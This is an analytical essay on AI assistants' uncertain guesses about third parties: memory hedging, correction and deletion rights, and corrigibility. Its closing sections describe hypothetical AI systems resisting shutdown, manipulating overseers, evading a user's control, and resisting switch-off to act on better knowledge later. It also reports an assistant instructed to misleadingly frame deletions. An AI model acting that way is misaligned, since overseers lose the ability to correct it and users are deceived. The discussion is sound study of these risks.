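If the probability that Ben is ill is 21%, acting on that guess is worthwhile only if the benefit when it is right exceeds about 3.8 times the harm when it is wrong. Suggesting that Ana be kind to Ben easily meets this condition, since it does almost no harm if he is well. Telling his manager that he may be ill almost certainly does not. The double counting that produced the mistaken 44% lowers the threshold to 1.3, which could be enough to make the system recommend a bad idea.

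Shaikh and colleagues have Gumbo apply a similar rule when it decides whether to interrupt someone with a suggestion. The rule also counts the harm of staying silent when the user needed help. But Gumbo's instructions cover only the user's gains and losses. Suppose there is a 21% chance that Ben is depressed, and Ana is considering choosing Carla over him to lead a project. Ana gains 4 from choosing Carla if Ben is depressed and loses 1 if he isn't, because Carla is slightly less suited to the project. The ratio of gain to loss is 4, so an assistant that counts only Ana's interests recommends Carla. If Ben isn't depressed and loses 5 by missing the project, the total loss is 6, the ratio falls to 0.67, and the recommendation is clearly wrong. A modest confidence level therefore protects Ben from premature action only if the assistant counts his losses too.

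### Harms that remain when the number is right

A correct figure is valuable because it prevents false certainty. Ana would learn that the assistant thinks depression unlikely, and she might ask Ben how he is before rearranging his work. But she may never have thought of depression herself, and she would now learn that the assistant had considered it and judged Ben more than twice as likely as the average colleague to be depressed. A low number doesn't make that suspicion harmless. An assistant that knew nothing about anyone could write "depressed: 8%" on every colleague's page and be perfectly calibrated, and most of them would still object.

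Hedged statements about people can still make them uncomfortable. In Shaikh's screen study, one proposition said a participant "may be experiencing stress or pressure" from unread emails. That participant felt validated, but another found propositions of this kind judgmental, and a third wanted to hide propositions about ability "even if they were true". In the email study, uncomfortably accurate propositions often had low confidence scores. One participant said it "feels kind of weird" to see such insights in writing.

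Calibration can't solve the problem of true guesses, because calibration is a property of many claims taken together. Suppose assistants store a 21% chance of depression for each of 1,000 people, and 210 of them are in fact depressed. The guesses are perfectly calibrated, yet the assistants hold a false suspicion about 790 people and a true one about 210 who may have been hiding their illness. Better evidence would clear many of the 790, but it would also expose the 210 with more certainty.

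It makes sense to record how sensitive a claim is separately from how likely it is, as Monteiro and colleagues do. In their illustration, someone asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the system infers with 78% confidence that the person feels pressure to work while ill, and rates the inference's sensitivity at 84%. Some of their participants wanted wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed, while others would accept an accurate inference but wanted to restrict who else could use it. A confidence level helps with wrong inferences but does very little to address concerns about accurate ones.

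Uncertainty can even make matters worse by giving the assistant a reason to find out more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* distinguishes between uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question and uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. For the latter, it recommends retrieving more information or training the model further. In Ben's case, retrieving more information could mean searching his emails to Ana for signs of low mood.

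In the project example, an assistant that considers only Ana's interests has much more to gain from prying when it is unsure whether Ben is depressed. If the probability that he is depressed is 21%, choosing Carla is worth 0.03 to Ana on average (0.21 × 4 − 0.79 × 1, calculated with the unrounded probability). If the assistant knew for certain, it would recommend Carla only when Ben was depressed, which would be worth 0.83 on average. Certainty would therefore add 0.8. If the assistant were already 95% sure that he was depressed, certainty would add only 0.05.

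Users may encourage a system to collect more data when it is uncertain. Shaikh and colleagues found that participants who had worried about privacy began to offer the system more data once they saw how useful it was. One participant suggested that the system ask the user about low-confidence propositions. Asking is less intrusive than a search, but in Ben's case it would invite Ana to speculate about his health. A designer could instead bar the system from collecting more data to resolve doubts about the health of anyone other than the user.

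### Whether the doubt survives in memory

The discussion so far has assumed that the 21% figure stays with the claim. In practice, memory systems repeatedly shorten and merge their notes, and they can easily drop a statement of uncertainty when they do.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with hedged remarks, such as one that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both products rewrote the remarks as flat facts every time, while a store that saved each message word for word never did. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator, but the system never saw the conversation in which she lost the role. Both products still recorded the promotion as a fact, with no sign that it was out of date. An AI agent that relied on these records wrongly approved 69% of her access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It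 wrongly approved none when her loss of the role came up in the same conversation. Ana's assistant could likewise keep its guess about Ben for months if she hears about the baby at lunch and never types it.

The agents responded to doubt when it was part of the sentence. When told flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five language models wrongly approved 81% of requests. When told that she was "probably" one, two of them approved none, and the others approved between 24% and 40%. A separate label marking the record as unverified worked less well, and in the access task it made no difference to two of the five. This suggests that a percentage printed beside a flat statement that Ben is depressed may also work poorly. Instructing the agent to distrust the record made it refer every request to a human, even when the record was correct. It made good decisions again only when it could check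 the record against a reliable directory. For a claim about Ben's health, the comparable check would be to ask Ben.

These tests were small and used artificial scenarios, and it isn't clear how often ordinary memories go wrong in this way. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) compared faulty memories from two kinds of source. Of 20 from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar. Of 29 from real business emails, only 2 had, and the other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, an email asking Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report was stored as "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Only one person labelled the emails, and their repeat judgments matched the originals just 70% of the time, but the difference is large. An assistant that reads Ana's mail could therefore preserve every hedge and still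 store many false statements about her colleagues.

Asking another language model to check the memories may not catch many of the misleading ones. In one of Kwon's comparisons, a small model missed 14 of 20 misleading memories, often because it checked only whether the memory kept the core fact.

A better format helps. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims with their uncertainty either in a bracketed aside or in labelled fields, and had language models compress them. In the labelled format, the note about Ben might look like this:

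- Claim: Ben is depressed
- Source: inferred by the assistant from a message by Ana
- Certainty: unverified, about 21%
- As of: 3 March

Two models kept the stated uncertainty about 15 percentage points more often in the labelled format. Lengthening the bracketed aside didn't help. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had to condense eight notes into 25 words.

| Form of the doubt | Claim kept with its doubt | Claim kept as plain fact | Claim dropped |
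|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled field | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Bracketed aside | 21% | 28% | 52% |

(The second row adds to 101% because of rounding.) The middle column matters most for Ben, since he would be happy for the assistant to drop the claim. Labels reduced the worst outcome from 28% to 11%. Kwon compares the labels to the grammar of languages in which speakers must mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English speakers can leave this out, and so can software that summarises English.

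All three papers are by the same author, but other research supports their general finding. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty survived better. Ana is more likely to write "I guess he's just tired" than "the evidence is inconclusive". Repeated rewriting adds to the damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents' memories may help at first but become less useful as the agents keep rewriting them, and that some agents ended up doing worse than with no memory.

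Developers have begun to address the loss of qualifiers when notes are merged. *MEMOIR* (2026) instructs the language model to keep qualifiers and both sides of any conflict. The merged version replaces the originals only if at least 60% of the votes from a panel of language-model judges are that nothing was lost, at least 45% of the significant words survive, and the text is at least 10% shorter. The word check ignores very common words, which could well include "may", so catching a lost qualifier depends largely on the judges.

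The surest way to preserve Ana's doubts is to keep her original message with the note. But being fair to Ben in this way means the assistant stores more about him, and for longer.

### Existing rules for labelling guesses

Regulators and investigators have long kept uncertain records about people, and some of their rules would suit an assistant. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) advises organisations to label AI inferences about people as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" and to record where the data came from and which AI system drew the inference. If a wrong inference could affect someone, that person may ask the organisation to add information that counters it. The guidance has been under review since Britain changed its data protection law in June 2025. Following it would considerably improve the note about Ben, but he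 can't ask for a counter-statement because he doesn't know the note exists.

Police forces in the EU have a related duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires member states to ensure that police and other criminal justice authorities distinguish, "as far as possible", personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a legal paper, lists separating facts from opinions among the law's conceptual difficulties. In Ana's message, for example, "arrives late" is a fact and "may be depressed" is an assessment, but "looks tired" is partly both. An assistant could avoid some of this difficulty by recording who made each claim and how, which it usually knows, instead of deciding which claims count as facts.

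Intelligence agencies grade the source and the information separately. In the NATO system, a letter from A to F rates how reliable the source is, and a number from 1 to 6 rates how credible the claim is. F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for judging. Ana might be a B, usually reliable, and her report that Ben arrives late might be a 2, probably true. The guess about depression comes from a language model whose record on such guesses nobody has measured, so its grade would be F6. A single figure of 21% doesn't show that difference and looks more precise than it is. British police also attach a handling code to intelligence reports, which sets conditions on who may receive them, while a confidence level doesn't restrict who sees a claim.

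Labelling a guess as uncertain can also work against the person it describes. According to the ICO, a record of an opinion isn't necessarily inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it or it later proves wrong, as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion. The same reasoning would probably cover a properly labelled guess. If Ben turned out to be well, "may be depressed, 21%" could still be an accurate record of the assistant's estimate, and he would find it harder to have the note corrected than if it had simply called him depressed.

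## Can the people described get the model corrected or deleted?

Complaints about wrong computer records are much older than AI assistants. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) published an influential response to them. Its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, they concluded that it was becoming much easier for record systems to affect people than the other way round. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a legal code based on five principles:

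- No system of personal records may be secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how others use it.
- People must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

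A third-party model can break both the rule against secret systems and the rule about correction. Ben can't correct a page about him in Ana's copy of Muse if he doesn't know the page exists. Meta could reply that Muse is no secret, since the company advertises it and journalists have described its pages. But Ben can know about Muse without knowing whether Ana's copy has a page on him, and the committee also wanted every organisation to announce once a year how people could find out whether it held data on them. Meta might also argue that the committee meant organisations' records, not one person's notes. That would be a good defence of Ana's diary, but it is weaker for notes that a company's software wrote.

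What Ben lacks is *correctability*, which concerns who can inspect, change or delete a record about a person. (Whether people can correct the AI system's own conduct is a separate matter.) Three parties could correct the note about him, and their powers are very unequal:

| Party | What they can see today | What they can change today |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the user | Her conversations and the notes the assistant shows her | Those notes and conversations |
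| The provider | Potentially everything on its computers, unless only Ana holds the key | Stored text, future training data and filters on the assistant's answers |
| Ben, the third party | Nothing, unless the provider or Ana shows him | Nothing directly |

Ana has the most practical control. She can open Muse's files and, according to TIME, ask it to export them. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that all users should have this kind of access because an agent's memory may contain wrong inferences. It also suggests that regulators set rules on how many clicks it takes to reach the controls.

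But people mostly correct the mistakes they notice. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes users of AI companions who kept finding outdated or invented memories. One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another thought a week was long enough for a companion to remember a passing mood. These users could recognise the errors because the memories were about them or about characters they had created. Ana may not know that the guess about Ben is wrong. The participant who wanted moods forgotten also found personal academic details in material about somebody else, so an assistant could conceivably attribute Ana's troubles to Ben.

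The provider could correct the note without Ana's help, unless it let only her unlock her files, as Meta plans to do. In that case, only Ana could carry out a request from Ben.

### A request from Ben

Suppose Ben learns that a colleague uses an AI assistant, and he asks the provider what it knows about him. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a similar request to OpenAI. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for all of their personal data that it had used to train its models. The first reply was unsatisfactory, and a fuller one came 16 months after the request, once regulators had become involved. The person still thought access was too difficult. OpenAI then explained that its training data are not indexed by person, so it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address but would miss other mentions. It found no trace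 of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission closed the case after hearing nothing more from the person.

An assistant's memory should be easier to search, since the software may already have sorted it by person, though separately for each user. Searching every account for Ben's verified email address would find a full page about him that includes the address, but would miss the line "Ben, colleague".

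Next, Ben has to prove who he is. Clicking a link in an email shows that he controls the address, or shares a computer with someone who does. It doesn't show that he is the Ben in the note, and if Ana works with two Bens, the wrong one could read about the other's mood. Stricter checks would reduce this risk but require the provider to collect more information about him. How much proof the provider needs should depend on the request, because letting a stranger read the guess could do real damage, while deleting it for the wrong Ben would do Ana very little harm.

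Showing Ben the note could also expose what Ana said in confidence, even if the provider left out her words. Letting him request deletion without seeing anything would be safer. He would ask the provider to remove any guesses about his health, and software would search the accounts. He would get the same reply whether or not it found one, so the reply would reveal nothing about Ana. But Ben would have to trust the provider, or an outside auditor who tested the process with planted records. These requests should also cover only the assistant's own conclusions. Otherwise a violent man could use them to erase what his wife had told her assistant about him.

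If Ben does see the guess, the right to object would spare him from having to prove it wrong. HEW's committee similarly wanted people to be able to contest whether data were complete, pertinent and necessary to keep, as well as whether they were accurate. Ben could argue that an assistant doesn't need a view of his mood to move a meeting.

### Ben's account against Ana's

Ben may also dispute something Ana said. She remembers him arriving late for weeks, while he remembers three bad mornings after his baby was born. The provider can't investigate what happened in their office, so it needs a rule for conflicting accounts.

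The provider could overwrite Ana's version with his. This would stop the assistant from relying on a claim he rejects, but it would also let him edit her record of her own experience. A manager accused of bullying, for example, could replace the accusation with his own account. Alternatively, the provider could keep her version and attach his. HEW's committee recommended this for unresolved disputes, and added that the person's claim must accompany the disputed data whenever an organisation later discloses them.

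Attaching Ben's statement to an assistant's notes creates its own problems. Memory systems often drop qualifications when they shorten notes, so his statement could be lost while Ana's account remains. The statement also gives the assistant new information about him, which Ana could read. For the guess about depression, a statement may even do harm, because "May be depressed; Ben denies this" would make a reader more suspicious than a page that didn't mention his mood.

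The better remedy depends on the claim and on who is in a position to know:

| Entry | Who is best placed to know | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | Ana and Ben | Keep it with a date and Ben's statement |
| Looks tired | Ana, since it is her impression | Label it as hers and let it expire |
| May be depressed | Ben | Delete it |

This would leave Ana's testimony unchanged and let Ben veto the system's speculation about his health. It works only if the assistant has recorded which claims came from Ana.

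### What remained after deletion in five assistants

All of this assumes that deleting something removes it. Jarin and colleagues tested this in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five assistants published in November 2026. The audit ran about 3,800 sessions using two invented users, each with about 83 personal details. The researchers checked what the assistants had stored by looking at the memory shown to users, asking for a general summary, and asking about each detail in turn. They also asked less direct questions, which sometimes drew out details that an assistant had denied having.

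After ordinary conversations, visible memory contained an average of about 21% of the 83 details, while questions about individual details revealed about 42%, so users could see only half of what they could get by asking. The paper's headline figure, that visible memory revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored, refers to this average gap of 21.2 percentage points. It does not mean that users could see four fifths of what was stored. The middle column below adds each assistant's gap to its visible share.

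| Assistant | Details in visible memory | Details revealed by specific questions | Answers disclosing a detail after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

The gap between a system's visible memory and its answers to specific questions varied widely. Claude's visible memory matched its answers, while Gemini and Copilot showed users nothing. In a second set of conversations, where the invented users pasted in text containing words such as "remember", the average gap rose to 25.5 points.

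For the last column, the researchers deleted both the conversations and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still disclosed some details. The figures are averages across direct and indirect questions and both sets of conversations. In the worst case, ChatGPT disclosed the detail in 28.3% of its answers to direct questions. The details disclosed after deletion included medical histories, sexual orientation and estrangement from parents. The researchers had chosen unusual details so that an assistant couldn't easily guess them, but relationship status has so few possible values that a lucky guess is easy.

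These results are worrying but imprecise. The study used free accounts, and a longer wait might have given lower figures, since providers acknowledge that deletion takes time to reach all their systems. Copilot disclosed details in 23.8% of its direct answers after ordinary conversations but only 1.9% after conversations with extra memory cues, a difference the cues can hardly explain. Some of the "hidden" memory might also be left over from old conversations, which the researchers had deleted before comparing visible and stored memory, since their own results show that deletion was incomplete. They planted only details about the account holder, so the study does not show whether assistants delete details about a user's colleagues any more reliably.

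Deleting a detail from the assistant also doesn't delete copies it has already sent elsewhere. In a separate test, Gemini put 59 of the 83 details into emails to an outside recipient at least once. If Ana's assistant had emailed the guess to their manager, deleting it from her memory file would leave the copy in the manager's inbox.

Users may also believe they have deleted more than they have. TIME found that when a user asks Muse to forget something, Meta instructs it not to mention that the original message may remain in the chat, or to "frame that as something Muse failed to erase". Ana can scroll up and see the message herself, but if she doesn't, she might assure Ben in good faith that everything is gone while the assistant still has the remark it based its guess on.

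### From text files to trained weights

A line in a text file is the easiest kind of record to correct. Once someone deletes "may be depressed", the language model no longer reads it. There is some evidence that such edits also change how a model represents a person internally. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) edited written profiles of users and found that the model's internal representation of each user shifted smoothly in a consistent direction. However, these representations grouped people by the wording of their profiles and matched the genres they had reviewed no better than chance. Rewriting Ben's page would therefore probably change how the assistant treats him, even if the new version were false.

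Derived summaries are harder to correct. By the time Ana deletes the line, the assistant may have combined it with a missed deadline to write "Ben is struggling", and used that in a summary of her whole team. To correct these summaries, the assistant needs a log of which entries went into each one, so that it can find those affected and rewrite them without the deleted line. Even then, it could draw the same conclusion from other messages. Khan and colleagues' system usually did so after the researchers deleted the posts behind its guesses.

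Trained weights are the hardest place to make a correction because no single number contains the claim about Ben. *Knowledge editing* tries to change one fact by adjusting a small part of the network. A common approach treats one layer as a matrix, W, that turns an internal pattern, k, into an output, Wk. Suppose k stands for Ben's mood and Wk leads the model to describe him as depressed. To get a different output, v, the editor replaces W with:

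W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit works for that pattern. But for any other pattern, q, the output also changes, by:

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

This is zero only if q and k don't overlap. If q stands for the mood of another Ben and the last fraction is 0.3, the model's answer about him moves by 30% of the correction. Practical methods adjust the formula to protect other facts but can't guarantee that nothing else will change. A differently worded question about the first Ben may also produce a pattern far enough from k that the model still gives the old answer.

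*Unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods train the existing model further to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted text while preserving its performance on everything else. The result is difficult to verify because a model may omit a fact when answering one question but state it when answering another. Jarin and colleagues quote draft ICO guidance acknowledging that a correction may require retraining or deleting the model.

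Ben's more immediate obstacle is that someone would first have to find Ana's remark in the training data, which OpenAI's answer to the Irish regulator suggests would be hard. However, a model is much less likely to repeat a remark that appeared once in its training data than one that appeared many times. The sensible protection is to keep such remarks out of training.

### The complaints about ChatGPT

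In a complaint brought by the privacy group noyb, a public figure objected that ChatGPT kept getting their date of birth wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could filter answers to certain prompts, such as those containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about the person. If the name were common, the filter could also block information about many other people.

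The second complaint, described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number and sex of his children. OpenAI responded, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the complaint related to an older version of ChatGPT, which had since been improved with online search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story, but argues that the false information may still be in the model and that only full retraining could guarantee its removal.

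There may never have been a false record to remove. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that models generate such statements anew rather than copying errors from the training data, and asks whether all of them are personal data. If the murder story existed only as a tendency to produce certain words, there was no entry to correct, and changing the system's output may have been the only remedy. That wouldn't excuse a provider from correcting the note about Ben, which is ordinary text stored in a known place.

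noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the birth-date case as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after filing. The Irish regulator now leads the investigation of Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

### Adjusting what a model believes during a conversation

Researchers have also tried to give people control over what a language model assumes about them while it is answering. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that showed a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a trait from the model's internal activity. If x is that activity and θ is a set of learned weights, the probe estimates the probability of a trait as σ(x · θ), where σ squeezes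 any number into the range from 0 to 1. To change the model's assumption, they added a multiple of a learned direction, v:

x′ = x + Nv

The number N sets the strength of the change. In tests with 30 questions per trait, 93% to 100% of the answers matched the trait the researchers had set. When they set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

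Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Some participants found the estimates uncomfortable, but one woman said that if the model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". She also found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male on the dashboard, which made the system's assumption about her false.

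Chen's study used a single model that is now old. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for three open models and 13 traits. It compresses each model's beliefs about its user into 128 numbers, which can be read, changed and written back. On Llama-3.1-8B, writing a new belief changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen trait, compared with 21% for adjusting the model's raw internal activity and 13% for a random change. But writing a new belief also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. If the same happened with Ben's mood, correcting the assistant's belief about it could also change its assumptions about his competence.

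Their results also show why a display may miss the beliefs that matter most. On the same model, a probe trained on conversations in which users stated their traits got an F1 score of 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar conversations. It scored only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the traits, while the new method scored 0.67. A tool could therefore reliably display a stated trait, such as "can't eat nuts", and still miss an inferred one, such as "may be depressed". Holmov and colleagues also used the model's own answers as their standard of correctness, so even a perfect reading would reveal only what the model believes.

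Both tools concern the user, who can see the display and knows the right answer. A version for third parties would let Ana adjust the assistant's estimate of Ben's mood. It would also have to repeat the adjustment whenever the assistant retrieved the old note, so deleting the note would be simpler and help Ben more.

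## Does uncertainty about people keep an AI open to correction by humans?

Besides deleting the note about Ben, people may need to correct the assistant itself. If it keeps steering work away from colleagues it believes are ill, its provider may want to retrain it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's readiness to let authorised people do this. It is separate from whether people can correct the system's records, since an assistant that shuts down when asked could still have held a false note about Ben for years, and one that lets Ana edit every note could secretly copy itself to a second computer so that nobody could stop it.

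Some researchers think AI systems would accept correction more readily if they were uncertain about what people want. If so, an AI's uncertainty about Ben could help him by making the AI more open to correction, as well as by keeping it from overstating what it knows about him.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible system as one that meets at least four requirements:

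- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

They expect a capable system to fail these requirements by default. Whatever goal the system has, it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both. An obvious remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but the right amount is hard to set. If the reward is too small, the system gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the system gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

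### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes replacing machines that have fixed goals with machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Because they are uncertain, they can treat an objection as evidence that they are about to make a mistake, whereas a machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to heed it.

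Carried out in full, the proposal involves modeling everyone on Earth. Russell writes that a machine could learn "billions of different predictive preference models", one per person, and thinks this is feasible partly because Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. Machines would also share what they learn. In one example, household robots in Berkeley, California, find that members of the Green Party are more often vegetarian than other Americans, and a robot that arrives in a Green household immediately adjusts its expectations about people it has only just met.

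Russell adds that machines would share such data "subject to privacy constraints, of course". He argues earlier that personal assistants can learn from many users' pooled data without sacrificing privacy, because algorithms can work on encrypted data. He also expects people to trust an assistant only if its main obligation is to its user rather than to the company that made it. Encryption would keep others from reading Ben's information, but it wouldn't give him a say in whether a machine models him, and the assistant's main obligation would be to Ana, its user, rather than to Ben.

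Russell's proposal needs doubt about what is worth doing, which also sets it apart from a confidence score. "May be depressed, 21%" expresses doubt about a fact. Soares and colleagues give an example of a system with the wrong kind of doubt, which aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would have reason to study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Ana's assistant could likewise be very unsure about Ben's mood but completely sure that its job is to please Ana.

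### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine gains by letting a human stop it. The machine can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human. The human knows what the action is worth, but the machine has only probabilities about its worth.

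Suppose Ana's assistant is considering accepting an invitation for her. There is a 90% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, because the host may be someone she is avoiding. Its options have these average values:

- Accept at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose it and wait for Ana: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting gains 2, all of it from the bad case that Ana would stop. In general, if U is the value of the action and E means the average over the machine's beliefs, the gain from deferring to a human who always decides correctly is:

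Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is what the human and the machine achieve together if the human allows only good actions, and the second is the best the machine can do alone. The gain is never negative, but it falls to zero once the machine is certain. If the assistant knows that accepting is worth +10, it gets 10 whether or not it asks. The assistant may also act without asking before it is certain. At 99% confidence, the gain from waiting is only 0.2, so it will go ahead if interrupting Ana would make her worse off by 0.5. Russell thinks this is right, since her time is valuable.

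The result describes an idealised machine. Muse and ChatGPT are language models shaped by training and written instructions, and they don't calculate Δ before they act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another possible source of corrigibility. The researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a system might reliably accept correction if its training rewarded deference and penalised attempts to avoid shutdown.

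### What happens when Ben bears the cost

Ana's veto protects her because she knows how an action affects her. Suppose her assistant sells Ben her car and exploits his urgent need for one, leaving Ana 5 better off and Ben 20 worse off, a combined loss of 15. If Ana judges by her own interests, she approves. An assistant that serves only her has no reason to ask, because it already knows she gains 5. If it were less certain about her preferences, it would ask her more often, but that would help Ben only if Ana cared about him and the assistant told her how much the deal would hurt him.

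Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, has promised to attend an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general on the same evening. Robbie discovers the conflict and arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed. Russell concludes that loyalty to an owner can't work unless the machine also considers other people's preferences. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in a review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, arguing that if nearly everyone has such a robot, the other robots will watch for violations and work together to discourage them. That might deter Robbie from interfering with planes, but it helps Ben less because his own assistant can't see what Ana's has on file.

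Researchers are working to make agents more loyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces a 10,298-example test of whether AI agents protect the interests of the people they represent. Ana has good reason to want an agent that scores well, but a high score would not be evidence that the agent would spare Ben.

One remedy is to require the assistant to weigh Ben's interests itself. It needn't value them as highly as Ana's. If each point of loss to Ben counts as w points, the car deal is worth 5 − 20w, which is negative once w exceeds a quarter. But the assistant has to know that Ben would lose 20, which gives it a reason to learn more about him. The requirement can also make the assistant less corrigible. Suppose that warning Ben about a fault in the car would leave Ana 5 points worse off and him 20 points better off. Ana would stop the warning, so an assistant that weighed their interests equally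 would have a reason to evade her control. To remain corrigible, it would have to act on its concern for Ben only by objecting or declining to help.

Users may also resent such a duty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer can interfere with the loyalty the law expects of an agent by imposing its own definition of harmlessness. Russell concedes that nobody would buy a robot equally devoted to everyone.

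The provider could instead set a rule, such as that the assistant must not use a contact's personal circumstances in a negotiation. The assistant could follow this rule without estimating Ben's losses or learning more about him. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) suggests, as a starting point, that agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their users. Driving a hard bargain is usually legal, so Ben needs a stricter rule. But any such rule would also block some helpful actions. The rule against using personal circumstances, for example, would prevent the assistant from suggesting a discount because Ben is short of money. Russell also warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine with an incentive to bring something about will generally find a way around the wording of a prohibition.

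Ben could also get a switch, in the form of a channel for objections. He knows how much he would lose from the deal and would stop it. With a full veto, however, he could also block an action that left him 5 worse off and Ana 20 better off. If the assistant instead added up the gains and losses they each reported, Ben would have a reason to exaggerate his. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that serve several people and notes that these people may gain by misleading the machine about their preferences. A companion paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that people reveal their preferences honestly when they earn a large enough share of the benefits through their own actions before the machine acts. Ana's assistant doesn't observe Ben doing anything, so it can't learn his preferences this way. Someone would also have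 to tell Ben about each decision in time for him to object, which would expose Ana's plans.

Making Ana or the provider pay for the harm afterwards would remove the need to consult Ben in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats harm to outsiders as an externality, which liability can discourage only if a record traces the harm to whoever caused it. But the record of why Ben paid so much is in Ana's assistant, where he can't see it.

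### Where deference breaks down

Even when an action affects only Ana, she can make mistakes. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision about the invitation with probability e, whichever decision is right. Waiting for her is then worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This is better than acting at once, which is worth 7, only if e is below about 18%. If the assistant is 99% sure that accepting is good for her, the limit falls to about 2%, and it would overrule someone who was wrong one time in twenty. Overruling people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, an overconfident machine could overrule a sensible adult, while a machine that doubts everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to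 represent uncertainty accurately, which is hard to do for Ben because nobody checks the assistant's beliefs about him.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that learns preferences will accept shutdown if four conditions all hold. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. If Ana stops her assistant because of something Ben told her at lunch, the second of these fails unless the assistant was listening to their conversation.

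Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a deeper problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*. An uncertain machine defers to humans because they know something it doesn't. It could do better by observing them until it has learned all it can, and then acting without them. A machine that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its better knowledge later. Making human behaviour uninformative wouldn't help, because the machine would then have no reason to defer to it. If some doubt can never be resolved, the machine will do what looks best on average.

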